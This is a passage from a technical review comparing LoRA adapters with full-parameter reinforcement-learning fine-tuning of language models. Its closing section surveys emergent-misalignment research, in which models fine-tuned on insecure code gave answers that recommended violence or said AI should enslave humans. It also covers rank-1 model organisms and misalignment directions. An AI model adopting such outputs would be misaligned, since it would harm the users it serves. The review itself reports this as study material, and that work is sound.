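| Rank-16 adapter, all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, feed-forward only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Rank-1 adapter, all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |

Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, so two bits is about right. However, they reached these limits after 16,000 to 256,000 steps, and a GRPO run on one card may last 300, so these figures don't show how quickly an adapter can learn. But even at half a bit per parameter, the rank-1 adapter in the MATH example would have room for 1.5 million bits, nearly five times what the run could supply.

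Attention-only adapters store less, which fits the finding about layers. On the 0.5B Qwen model, a feed-forward adapter stored more than four times as much as an attention adapter of about the same size.

### How much reinforcement learning needs

Training seems to need far less than one bit per rollout. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the adapter well below rank 1 by training a short list of numbers that every adapted matrix shares. Fixed matrices, some random and some computed from the original weights, turn those numbers into a change to each matrix. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on hard maths problems and averaged its scores over six maths tests:

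| Trained parameters | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters of 16 bits each, 208 bits in total, produced about two thirds of the gain from full-parameter training. The full-parameter scores come from another group's paper, so small differences mean little. The method did less well on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, where training 100,352 parameters left the average 4.5 points short of full-parameter training. The headline result, a rise on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent with 13 parameters, needs some caution because the paper elsewhere gives the untrained model a score of 88.2.

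Supervised training with equally few parameters did much worse. On GSM8K it reached 83 percent with 13 parameters and 84 percent with 120, while GRPO reached 91 and 95 percent. Morris and colleagues suggest that in supervised training the model has to learn every token of an example, relevant or not, while the reward in reinforcement learning directs learning toward what matters.

Tan and colleagues found a similar difference when they planted secret codes in the training data. Supervised training stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit codes. GRPO stored none of it, because the model almost never guessed a code and so was almost never rewarded. On three-digit addition, where the model usually produced the right answer by itself, GRPO stored about 57 bits of information about particular examples, compared with 193 for supervised training at the same accuracy.

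Maths training of this kind may mostly make a model do reliably what it could already do sometimes. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford student project by Gernitis, measured this on Qwen3-1.7B. Before training, the model solved 30 percent of MATH problems in one attempt and 53.5 percent when given four. After GRPO, it solved about 55 percent in one attempt. Making an existing skill reliable takes little adapter capacity. A task that requires new knowledge could need much more, and the one-bit limit doesn't show how much, because it is only an upper limit on the information the reward supplies.

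### Richer rewards

If sparse rewards explain why small adapters are enough, richer rewards should require larger ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a richer reward, in which a stronger model scores every token the student writes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning scores only the finished answer.

Gernitis tested the prediction with 54 runs, using three kinds of reward, five ranks from 1 to 256 plus full-parameter training, and three random seeds for each combination. One reward checked only the final answer, one scored each reasoning step, and one scored every token. Rank 1 kept up with full-parameter training in all three:

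| Reward | Rank 1 | Rank 256 | Full-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 55.0 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Each step (best score during training) | 46.7 | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| Each token | 42.7 | 43.0 | 42.0 |

Gernitis concludes that this falsifies the capacity argument, but the test was too small for that. Each run had 100 steps of 16 rollouts, and no rollout could exceed 1,536 tokens. Even at a full bit per token, that is at most 2.5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about 1.1 million parameters and could hold around 2.2 million bits, so even the richest reward could barely exceed its capacity. The scores also come from only 100 test problems, so their margin of error is about five points either way.

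The step-by-step scores are the best each run reached before it collapsed. All of these runs collapsed regardless of adapter size, including the full-parameter ones. The model earned more reward by writing more steps, and eventually it wrote steps until it hit the length limit without giving an answer.

*SRPO* (2026), which also trains with token-level supervision, reports that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8 percent of the full-parameter score on AIME 2024. The full-parameter score was 73.3, so the adapter fell short by 1.6 points, or about half of one problem out of thirty. The paper suggests that dense supervision suits adapters because each example gives a clearer gradient, which is nearly the opposite of the capacity argument.

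### Room to learn is not ease of learning

The weakest step in the argument is the last, which assumes that an adapter with enough capacity will learn equally well. Thinking Machines Lab's own results contain two gaps that capacity cannot explain. The large-batch penalty did not shrink as the rank rose, and the attention-only adapter of rank 256 learned more slowly even though its roughly 250 million parameters were more than enough for a small dataset. In both cases the adapter could have stored what full-parameter training learned, but it learned it more slowly.

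The theory of Chen and colleagues gives one reason this can happen. In an ordinary adapter with a large rank, most of the learning happens in the matrix $B$, while $A$ stays close to its random starting values. Training is therefore largely limited to changes that use a more or less random set of directions in the layer's input. That is often enough, but the parameter count does not show whether those directions suit a given task.

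The bit count is a good reason to expect that a small adapter will have enough capacity for reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. It does not predict how fast the adapter will learn or what rank a new task needs. The researchers say they cannot yet forecast this accurately.

### Two thirds of the arithmetic

Thinking Machines Lab also calculates that an adapter needs only about two thirds of the arithmetic of full-parameter training for each pass. Take a weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, and count the multiplications for one token:

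| Operation | Full-parameter training | Adapter of rank $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the output $Wx$ | $N^2$ | $N^2$ |
| Pass the gradient back to the layer before | $N^2$ | $N^2$ |
| Compute the gradient of $W$ | $N^2$ | none |
| All three operations for $A$ and for $B$ | none | $6Nr$ |
| Total | $3N^2$ | $2N^2 + 6Nr$ |

For a weight matrix of width $N$ and an adapter of rank $r$, a LoRA training step takes $2/3 + 2r/N$ times as much computation as a full fine-tuning step. At a width of 4,096, that ratio is 0.68 at rank 32 and 0.79 at rank 256, and the saving disappears at about rank 683. Activation checkpointing, which most people with one card use, repeats the forward pass and raises the ratio to about three quarters at low ranks.

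Measured times are less favourable to adapters. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed both methods on an A100 with models of 0.3 to 1.5 billion parameters, and adapters were 11 to 47 percent slower in every case. Ko attributes this to the GPU having to multiply by the small matrices $A$ and $B$ one after another. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports about 15 percent lower throughput on eight H100s with an unoptimized implementation. For GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B, Chen and colleagues found similar times per step, but full-parameter training used more than twice the memory.

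Hugging Face's manual repeats the two-thirds figure as a benefit of adapters, but on one GPU it is better to expect no speed-up. In GRPO, generating the rollouts takes most of the time. If it takes 70 percent, cutting the rest by a third would shorten the run by only 10 percent.

### Replications

Independent tests matter because Thinking Machines Lab sells adapter training through a service called Tinker. It announced the service on 1 October 2025, within days of the study, and planned to charge by usage, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*. The company says it wants to make fine-tuning widely accessible and easy to customize. It also reported where adapters fall short and described its experiments in enough detail for others to repeat them.

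Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* is a guide to LoRA training in TRL. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3-3B, its own small model, on maths problems for 500 steps, once with a rank-1 adapter and once in full, using a learning rate ten times higher for the adapter. It reports that the two reward curves match and that the adapter used much less memory. *Tiny Recursive Models for Very Specific Problems*, from The Kaitchup, a newsletter about training and running language models, says that the same curves overlap at first, but that full-parameter training then pulls ahead and stays there. The curves show reward on the training problems, so they don't show which model would do better on new ones.

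Gernitis wrote a separate GRPO program, checked its loss and gradients against TRL's, and found no difference beyond noise between rank 1 LoRA and full-parameter training on MATH. The model was smaller than the 8B models in the original reinforcement learning experiments, and the runs were short, but of the replications, this one most clearly supports the original result.

kalomaze's *RL Learning with LoRA* reports less favourable results. It compares ranks 1, 4, 16 and 64 on three tasks, using Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning library, prime-rl. In the first, Qwen3-4B had to keep a growing list of names in alphabetical order. Full-parameter training did slightly better, but rank 1 learned the task. In the second, the same model had to put shuffled sentences back in order and was rewarded only for a perfect answer. After 100 steps, ranks 1 and 4 were well behind 16 and 64. The third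 task used maths problems and a 7B model already able to reason at length, and the gaps between ranks were wider still.

The last two tasks had no full-parameter run, so they show that rank matters but not whether a high-rank adapter would have matched full training. kalomaze also divided $\alpha$ by the square root of the rank and used the same learning rate for every rank. By Thinking Machines Lab's reasoning, this makes the first updates of a rank-64 adapter about eight times as large as those of a rank-1 adapter, so some of the difference between ranks may come from larger steps. The low-rank runs were also still improving when they stopped.

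The Kaitchup also found a gap, with rank 64 doing notably better than rank 1 in a task that rewarded gpt-oss 20B for writing faster matrix-multiplication code. But the notebook for that test misnamed some layers and adapted only the attention matrices, which Thinking Machines Lab had already found to be a poor choice. A later issue, The Kaitchup's *This Week*, reports that rank 1 usually learned very little in the newsletter's own GRPO experiments outside the familiar maths setups, and advises against tiny ranks.

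Someone with a single GPU has little reason to stick to rank 1, because going from rank 1 to rank 32 adds only about 1.4 GB for Qwen3-8B.

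## Later tests that found a gap between adapters and full-parameter training

The claim that adapters lose nothing went against earlier evidence from supervised training. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full-parameter training in continued pretraining and in instruction tuning, and rank 256 caught up only in instruction tuning. Capturing 90 percent of the change that full-parameter training made to the weights took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

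*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reviews this study and others like it. In one, LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full-parameter training on more than 100 language tasks. In another, which used 10 to 20 seeds, LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 points lower on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

Their own experiment suggests that tuning accounts for part of such gaps. They trained two models with 400 million parameters to judge whether a user's prompt is safe, with up to 15 seeds per condition. At learning rates fixed in advance, full-parameter training scored 2 to 3 points higher than adapter training. For one of the two models, they then ran the same search for the best learning rate with both methods, and the gap shrank to within a margin they had set beforehand. At the original rates, training the adapter to write a one-sentence reason after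 its verdict added 4.0 points and also closed the gap, while training it to write a meaningless sentence of the same length added nothing.

### More than twelve kinds of adapter

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a broad test for reinforcement learning in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They started from a 1.5B Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's long reasoning, and trained it further on about 17,400 maths problems with DAPO, the GRPO variant. They rewarded only a correct final answer. The LoRA adapter had rank 32 and covered all seven matrices in each layer. Every method used the same learning rate, 0.00001.

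| Method | What it trains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 40.5 |
| Full-parameter | every weight | 44.9 |
| LoRA | $A$ and $B$ | 42.5 |
| DoRA | $A$, $B$ and a length for each column | 46.6 |
| AdaLoRA | an adapter that shifts its rank between matrices | 44.2 |
| LoRA+ | $A$ and $B$, with a higher learning rate for $B$ | 43.9 |
| MiSS | one small matrix, expanded to full size | 43.4 |
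| LoRA-FA | $B$ only | 43.0 |
| rsLoRA | $A$ and $B$, with $\alpha$ divided by $\sqrt{r}$ | 42.3 |
| LayerNorm tuning | constants in the normalization layers | 41.8 |
| VeRA | two short vectors between frozen random matrices | 40.7 |
| IA³ | factors that rescale a layer's signals | 22.3 |
| MiLoRA | $A$ and $B$, started from the weakest parts of $W$ | 18.0 |
| PiSSA | $A$ and $B$, started from the strongest parts of $W$ | 0.2 |

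LoRA got less than half of the gain from full-parameter training. Rank 1 scored 40.5, the same as the untrained model, while ranks 8 and 16 scored 42.3 and 43.9. Rank 16 beat rank 32 by 1.4 points, which gives some idea of the noise.

The paper's averages cover six maths tests but are not the plain means of the six scores it lists. Those means are 38.8 for full-parameter training, 40.6 for DoRA, and 36.6 for both LoRA and the untrained model, so DoRA still leads and LoRA shows no gain. Three of the tests have only 30 problems each, and the paper reports neither the standard deviations nor the number of training runs.

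The shared learning rate probably held LoRA back, since adapters tend to need a rate about ten times higher. Yin and colleagues tested only 0.00001 and lower rates, so a higher one might have closed some of the gap. They also report that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made no significant difference to LoRA, but LoRA scored 40.5 with GRPO and 42.5 with DAPO, a difference as large as its whole gain.

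They advise readers to stop using LoRA for this kind of training. On a 7B model, however, DoRA scored only 0.2 points higher than LoRA (55.0 against 54.8), and LoRA+ scored 55.5. They did not run full-parameter training at that size.

### DoRA and uneven ranks

*DoRA* (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation) separates the direction of each column of a weight matrix from its length. For each column it uses

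$$w' = m\,\frac{w + \Delta w}{\lVert w + \Delta w \rVert},$$

where $w$ is the frozen column, $\Delta w$ is the matching column of $BA$, and $m$ is a trained number that starts at the length of $w$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the model is unchanged at first.

If an adapter adds (1, 0) to the column (3, 4), which has length 5, LoRA uses the sum, (4, 4), which has length 5.66. DoRA scales the sum back to length 5, giving (3.54, 3.54), so only the column's direction changes. If training then raises the length $m$ to 6, the column becomes (4.24, 4.24). LoRA has to change both direction and length with the same two thin matrices.

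DoRA's extra numbers take little memory. On Qwen3-8B at rank 16, they increase the adapter from 43.6 to 45.0 million parameters. But they slow training because the program has to recompute the column lengths. In *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026), one DoRA run took 15.6 hours, against 12.4 for LoRA.

*When Gradient Importance Lies* (Sawant, 2026) tested whether giving more rank to layers with larger gradients improves GRPO training, using a 1.5B Qwen model and GSM8K. Uniform rank 32 scored 74.5 percent. Dividing the same total rank in proportion to each layer's gradients scored 70.0, and dividing it at random scored 67.5. The test had 200 problems and one seed, so the confidence intervals overlap. The result does not directly conflict with AdaLoRA's good score, because AdaLoRA also adjusts the ranks during training, which Sawant did not try.

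Sawant also found that any layers given more rank went on to have larger gradients, and concluded that rank itself makes a layer look important. Part of the increase must come simply from adapter size, because a higher-rank adapter has more numbers in its gradient and so a larger total. Whatever the cause, gradients measured at one set of ranks are a poor guide to choosing another.

### Why two initializations collapsed

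PiSSA and MiLoRA both work well in supervised training, so their scores of 0.2 and 18.0 are surprising. Both methods use the *singular value decomposition*, which writes a matrix as a sum of pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called its singular value. PiSSA moves the $r$ strongest pieces of $W$ out of the frozen weights and into $A$ and $B$, while MiLoRA moves the $r$ weakest.

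Yin and colleagues argue that PiSSA failed because it forces training to change the strongest pieces, which earlier work had found reinforcement learning mostly leaves alone. By that reasoning MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest pieces, should have done well, yet its reward rose and then collapsed. They suggest that the weakest pieces are so small that the adapter in effect starts at zero, and the gradient then pulls it toward the strong pieces. But ordinary LoRA starts at exactly zero and does not collapse, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

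Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a better explanation in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*. With both methods, they recorded much larger gradients than with LoRA, and the model drifted much faster from its earlier behaviour. GRPO and DAPO depend on small steps because each update uses answers from a slightly earlier version of the model.

A short derivation shows how the starting values affect the step size. Let $G$ be the gradient for the full matrix $W$ and $\eta$ the learning rate. Leaving out $\alpha/r$ and the optimizer's rescaling, one step changes the matrix by about

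$$\Delta W \approx -\eta\,(G A^\top A + B B^\top G).$$

In ordinary LoRA, $B$ is zero, so the second term vanishes. The rows of $A$ are random with a length of about 1, so the first term passes on part of $G$ at roughly its original size. In PiSSA, both terms multiply $G$ by the largest singular values of the weight matrix. If a singular value is 50, the model moves fifty times as far along the corresponding directions. The formula explains PiSSA's failure better than MiLoRA's, because MiLoRA uses the smallest singular values, and MiLoRA did take longer to fail.

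Zhang and colleagues propose taking only the directions from $W$, without their strengths, and starting $B$ at zero as usual. They report that this beats ordinary LoRA in maths training whether it uses the strongest directions or the weakest. PiSSA also uses the strongest directions, so the directions alone cannot have caused its collapse.

### Rank collapse

Kazakov and Javat found the opposite of the rank results above. They started from the Qwen3-8B base model with no supervised stage, so the model had to learn both the answer format and the maths from the reward. The reward gave a point for a correct answer, with smaller bonuses and penalties for layout. They trained for one pass through 5,399 of the hardest problems in DeepMath, using GRPO with a learning rate of 0.00001 and $\alpha$ fixed at 32.

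| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Full-parameter training scored 77.3 percent, two points below a rank-1 adapter. DoRA at rank 16 and QuanTA both scored 84.0 percent. QuanTA builds the change to $W$ from a chain of small arrays and can reach a high rank with few parameters.

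Those results come from a single seed. Over three seeds, full-parameter training averaged 73.2 percent with a standard deviation of 7.6, and DoRA averaged 74.4 percent with a standard deviation of 10.9, so DoRA's lead shrank from 6.7 points to 1.2. Kazakov and Javat therefore say only that DoRA and QuanTA are competitive with full-parameter training. The 79.3 for rank 1 also comes from one seed, so it does not show that rank 1 is better than full-parameter training. The failure at high rank is too large to be explained by variation between seeds, and a second seed confirmed it at rank 256.

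They describe DoRA as more stable than LoRA, but they tested it only up to rank 64, where it scored 75.0 percent and LoRA scored 73.1 percent. It is unknown whether DoRA would have remained stable at rank 128.

Larger batches made things worse. Because the run was always one pass through the data, they also meant fewer updates:

| Method | 64 rollouts per step (674 steps) | 128 (337 steps) | 256 (168 steps) |
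|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1 | 64.0 | 20.3 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0 | 67.6 | 22.5 |
| QuanTA | 84.0 | 72.2 | 65.8 |

At the largest batch size, rank 8 was still improving when the run ended, while ranks 64 and above stayed near the floor. "Collapse" is a misleading word for those higher-rank runs because they never started learning. Rank 256 still failed when the number of answers per problem was changed to 4 or 16.

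To look for a cause, they measured how many directions each trained change really used. With $p_i$ as the share of the squared singular values that belongs to piece $i$, the *effective rank* is

$$\rho = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank of a change is 2 if it consists of two equally strong pieces, and 1.4 if their strengths are 3 and 1. The rank-256 adapter had an effective rank of only 18, so it left most of its capacity unused. But effective rank does not predict failure, since the rank-128 adapter failed with an effective rank of 9.7 and the rank-32 adapter worked with 10.2. Kazakov and Javat conclude that the shape of the change matters more than its rank, but this describes the results without explaining them.

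Thinking Machines Lab had trained the same Qwen model at rank 128 without any collapse. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the combined effect of batch size, number of updates, learning-rate schedule and the rest of the setup, and do not claim that LoRA always fails above a particular rank. Thinking Machines Lab kept the learning rate constant, while Kazakov and Javat lowered it gradually because a constant rate made their model lose what it had learned. They also acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the boundary.

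On Enigmata, a set of logic puzzles, LoRA at rank 8 scored 11.8 percent, DoRA 16.6, full-parameter training 19.1 and QuanTA 20.6. This is again one seed, but the 7.3-point gap between LoRA and full-parameter training is much larger than any found in maths at low rank.

### Better rewards that an adapter did not use

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the Qwen3-4B base model on medical questions. No program can check the answers to these questions, so a language model acting as a judge rated each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. They tried different judges, with 100 steps of GRPO each, and ran three of the rewards with both a rank-32 adapter and full-parameter training. They tested the models on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where the base model scored 0.266 before this training.

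| Reward | Full-parameter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, GPT-4o mini | 0.296 | 0.295 |
| One judge, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 0.295 |
| Two judges, ignoring answers on which they disagree strongly | 0.330 | 0.295 |

With the weakest reward, the adapter matched full-parameter training. As the reward improved, only full-parameter training improved with it. The margin of error on each adapter score is about 0.02, so the gap of 0.035 in the last row is probably real, though it comes from one training run per method.

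Liu and colleagues suggest that the adapter ran out of capacity, but the rewards contained little information relative to its size. Each reward was an average of two ratings on a ten-point scale, which has 19 possible values, or about 4.2 bits, so 6,400 rollouts supplied fewer than 28,000 bits. A rank-32 adapter on this model has tens of millions of parameters. It seems more likely that the adapter learned too slowly. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.000005, the adapter's reward rose more slowly during training, and 100 steps left little time to catch up.

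The adapter's slower learning had the benefit of keeping its answers from growing much longer. Language models used as judges tend to give higher scores to long answers, and with the GPT-4o mini judge, full-parameter training lengthened the average answer from 1,610 to 3,869 characters, while the adapter's average stayed at 1,629. A length penalty did better than either, with a score of 0.314 and answers of 1,815 characters.

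Gernitis, whose rank-1 adapters kept up with full-parameter training, searched for the learning rate separately for each method and found 0.00003 for adapters and 0.00001 for full-parameter training. One result contradicts the claim that every rank matched full-parameter training. With the answer-only reward, rank 4 scored 46.7 against 55.3 for full-parameter training. This looks like noise, since ranks 1 and 16 did much better than rank 4.

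The project also traced the collapse under the step-by-step reward to step size. The program added up the rewards for all the later steps of an answer, so the advantages were spread about nine times as widely as under the per-token reward. This acts much like raising the learning rate ninefold. The spread peaked around training step 28, before the answers filled the length limit around training step 70. PiSSA also failed because its updates were too large, but their size had a different cause.

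In *SRPO*, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8 percent of the full-parameter score on AIME 2024, and a rank-64 adapter reached 95.5 percent. Differences this small could be chance, but the order was the same on the 500-problem MATH test (79.4 at rank 64, 80.1 at rank 128 and 81.2 for full-parameter training) and on both tests with a 32B model. Most likely there is a small gap that shrinks as rank increases. However, *SRPO* reports 52 million adapter parameters at rank 64, while adapting all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Qwen3-8B at that rank takes about 175 million. The adapters may therefore have covered fewer layers than the paper describes, which could account for some of the gap.

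### What smaller changes spared the model

Verma found that full-parameter training moved the weights about seven times as far from their starting values, relative to their size, as training a LoRA adapter did. No weight in either run moved by more than 1 percent of the typical spread of the weights in its matrix.

The factor of seven comes from an uncontrolled comparison between a 32B model after 100 steps of training with an adapter on 4-bit weights and a 14B model after 200 steps of full-parameter training. It is more certain that the two methods changed different parts of the model. The adapter could not change the token embedding layer, the output layer or the normalization layers, all of which changed in full-parameter training.

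Verma then tested 14B models on AIME in Qwen3's "thinking mode", in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The model scored 45.8 percent before maths training, 22.2 percent after full-parameter training on maths, and 46.7 percent after adapter training on maths. Verma thinks the drop came from changing the input and output layers. A full-parameter run with those layers frozen would test this, but the book does not include one. The adapter run was also half as long, which may explain part of the difference.

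Kazakov and Javat got a similar result with runs of equal length. On 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, the adapters scored between 10 and 11 percent and full-parameter training scored 1.4 percent, although it had done as well as the adapters on the training benchmark. The result comes from one seed. Thinking Machines Lab had seen no such drop after tuning the learning rate for each method, so the learning rate in Kazakov and Javat's full-parameter run may have been too high.

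Adapters do not protect old abilities in every setting, though the reinforcement learning results so far favour them. In a study that Alderete and colleagues review, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that adapters on a small text classifier added new directions to the weights, nearly at right angles to the existing ones, and that these made the model forget.

### The tests side by side

The tests differ in so many settings that no single setting explains every disagreement. This table leaves out Verma, whose runs differ in length and, in some cases, in model size. The lead is in percentage points.

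| Test | Starting model | Learning rate | Ranks | Rollouts per step × steps | Reward | Training runs | Full-parameter lead over LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 1.5B, already trained to reason | same for both | 1–32 | 128 × 1,024 | right or wrong | not given | 4.4 at rank 1, 2.4 at rank 32 |
| Kazakov and Javat | 8B base | same for both | 1–256 | 64 × 674 | right or wrong, plus layout | 1 for most ranks, 3 for full | −2.0 at rank 1, 0 at rank 32, 72.6 at rank 128 |
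| Liu and colleagues | 4B base | same for both | 32 | 64 × 100 | rating by a judge | 1 | 0.1 to 3.5 |
| Gernitis | 1.7B base | tuned for each | 1–256 | 16 × 100 | answer, step or token | 3 | 0.3 at rank 1, answer reward |
| *SRPO* | 8B after supervised training on reasoning | one rate given | 64, 128 | 256 × 500 | every token | 5 | 3.3 at rank 64, 1.6 at rank 128 |

The learning rate explains much of the difference between these results. The gap mostly vanished when Thinking Machines Lab and Gernitis tuned the rate separately for each method. LoRA trailed full-parameter training in the tests by Yin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, which used the same rate for both. The experiment on prompt safety showed the effect of the learning rate directly, though in supervised training. But Kazakov and Javat also used a shared rate and found no gap in maths at low ranks, so the learning rate cannot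 be the only factor.

The starting model may be as important. Rank made little difference below 64 when training began from a base model, but it made more difference when the model already reasoned well, as in the runs by Yin and colleagues and in *SRPO*. The results of kalomaze and of Morris and colleagues fit this pattern, since in both the smallest adapters did worst on the models that were already strongest at reasoning or maths. These experiments also differ in other ways, so confirming the pattern would require varying the rank on a reasoning model and tuning the learning rate for each rank.

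The evidence that batch size explains the gap is weak. In the runs by Kazakov and Javat, larger batches also meant fewer updates. Yin and colleagues got 43.0 with 32 rollouts per step and 42.5 with 128, which is no real difference. The evidence for reward type is also weak, because the one test in which a better reward opened a gap also used a low shared learning rate.

Many of the smaller disagreements may be due to chance. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation in which comparisons with one run per method showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones. The clearest example is DoRA, which beat full-parameter training by 1.7 points in one paper and 6.7 in another, but the larger lead nearly disappeared with two more seeds. DoRA may still be slightly better than LoRA, but the published runs do not show that.

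The failure at rank 128 remains unexplained. Thinking Machines Lab used ranks up to 512 without such a failure, and Gernitis successfully trained a base model at rank 256. That model could already solve more than a third of its problems, whereas the failed runs ended below 5 percent on much harder ones. At 4 percent, only about a quarter of groups of eight answers contain a correct one. But a shortage of correct answers would slow training at every rank, so it doesn't explain why rank 32 overcame it and rank 128 did not. Until the cause is known, a rank of 16 or 32 is the sensible choice on a single GPU because it avoids both the weak results at rank 1 and the failures at 128.

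## Alignment experiments on one GPU: small misaligned models and thousands of adapters

A loss of a point or two on a maths test matters little to alignment researchers studying why models misbehave. They need many models that differ in one known way, to trace a behaviour to its cause. With adapters, a university group can train dozens of such models, and one group trained tens of thousands.

### Models with a flaw put there on purpose

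Much of this work concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Some recommended violence, and others asserted that AI should enslave humans. The share was about half for the newer GPT-4.1.

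Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes nonsense from a model that training has merely damaged.

When the user in each training example asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, the model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone did not cause the effect. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up on the assistant's apparent intent in the examples. The misaligned models still refused openly harmful requests, so emergent misalignment differs from the loss of safety behaviour.

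OpenAI does not release GPT-4o's weights, so outsiders could read its answers but could not see what had changed inside it. Betley and colleagues also tested an open-weight 32B Qwen model, but the effect there was weaker, at 4.7 percent according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026). Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) set out to make better models to study, which they called *model organisms*, after the flies and mice used in biology labs. According to Betley and colleagues' summary of the results, the effect appeared in chat models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and up to 40 percent of answers were misaligned. The share rose with model size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma.

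By the 12-byte rule, training all the parameters of the smallest of these models takes only about 6 GB, not counting activations. Turner, Soligo and colleagues also showed that a single rank-1 adapter can cause the effect.

### What a rank-1 adapter makes visible

At rank 1, the matrices $B$ and $A$ shrink to one column $b$ and one row $a^\top$, and the adapted layer computes

$$y = Wx + \alpha\,(a^\top x)\,b.$$

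The product $a^\top x$ is a single number, so for any input the adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed direction, $b$. If it is the only adapter in the model, researchers know where the training acted and can measure how strongly it acts on each token. Full-parameter training of a 14B model changes 14 billion numbers, so researchers cannot locate or measure its effect this way.

Two findings came out of this early work. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported a sharp transition during training, when the adapter's direction turned abruptly. In a companion paper, Soligo and colleagues averaged a model's activations over misaligned answers, subtracted the average over aligned ones, and called the difference a *misalignment direction*, $v$. With $v$ scaled to length 1, they could remove it from any activation $h$ by computing

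$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v,$$

and the model then gave fewer misaligned answers. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice had nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means identical directions, 0 unrelated ones and −1 opposite ones).

Because the models are small and public, other groups could check both findings within about a year. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank-1 set-up on a 14B Qwen model and reproduced the misalignment. They then alternated between bad and good training. They looked for sharp turns by comparing the adapter's position at each step with its positions five steps earlier and later. They found one around step 200 of the first phase but none in the later phases, so a sharp turn is not a reliable sign that behaviour is changing.

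Differences in answer length also nearly led them to a wrong conclusion. About 40 good examples seemed to cure the model, and further bad training did not bring the misalignment back. But they noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) only partly replicated the shared direction. It compared directions from versions of a 32B Olmo model trained on different data. The directions from the models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, close to the earlier result. The directions from the medical model and a model trained on insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the code model's direction from the medical model increased the medical model's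 misalignment.

Li and colleagues also found that models gave worse answers to test questions that lay closer to the training data in the original model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73. They chose the best-performing layer for each model, which inflates that figure, but the same measure gave only −0.07 for models without the bad training. Emergent misalignment therefore looks more like ordinary generalization, strongest near the training data, than a switch to an evil character.

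Drake and Eberstadt give the best evidence that such a direction can cause the behaviour. They took one from a misaligned Qwen model and added it to another model that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent with a random direction of the same size. Removing a model's own direction cut its rate from 21 to 10 percent. But removing the direction is not a safe general remedy, because when they steered a model away from it during training on bad medical advice, the rate doubled in all three training runs, from about 24 to 50 percent.

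Using low-rank adapters may itself affect what researchers find. Drake and Eberstadt's 32B model, trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time with a low-rank adapter and 0.3 percent with full-parameter training. The full run used twice the adapter's learning rate, whereas Thinking Machines Lab recommends a rate about ten times higher for adapters than for full training, so tuning might change the gap.

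### Filling in a grid

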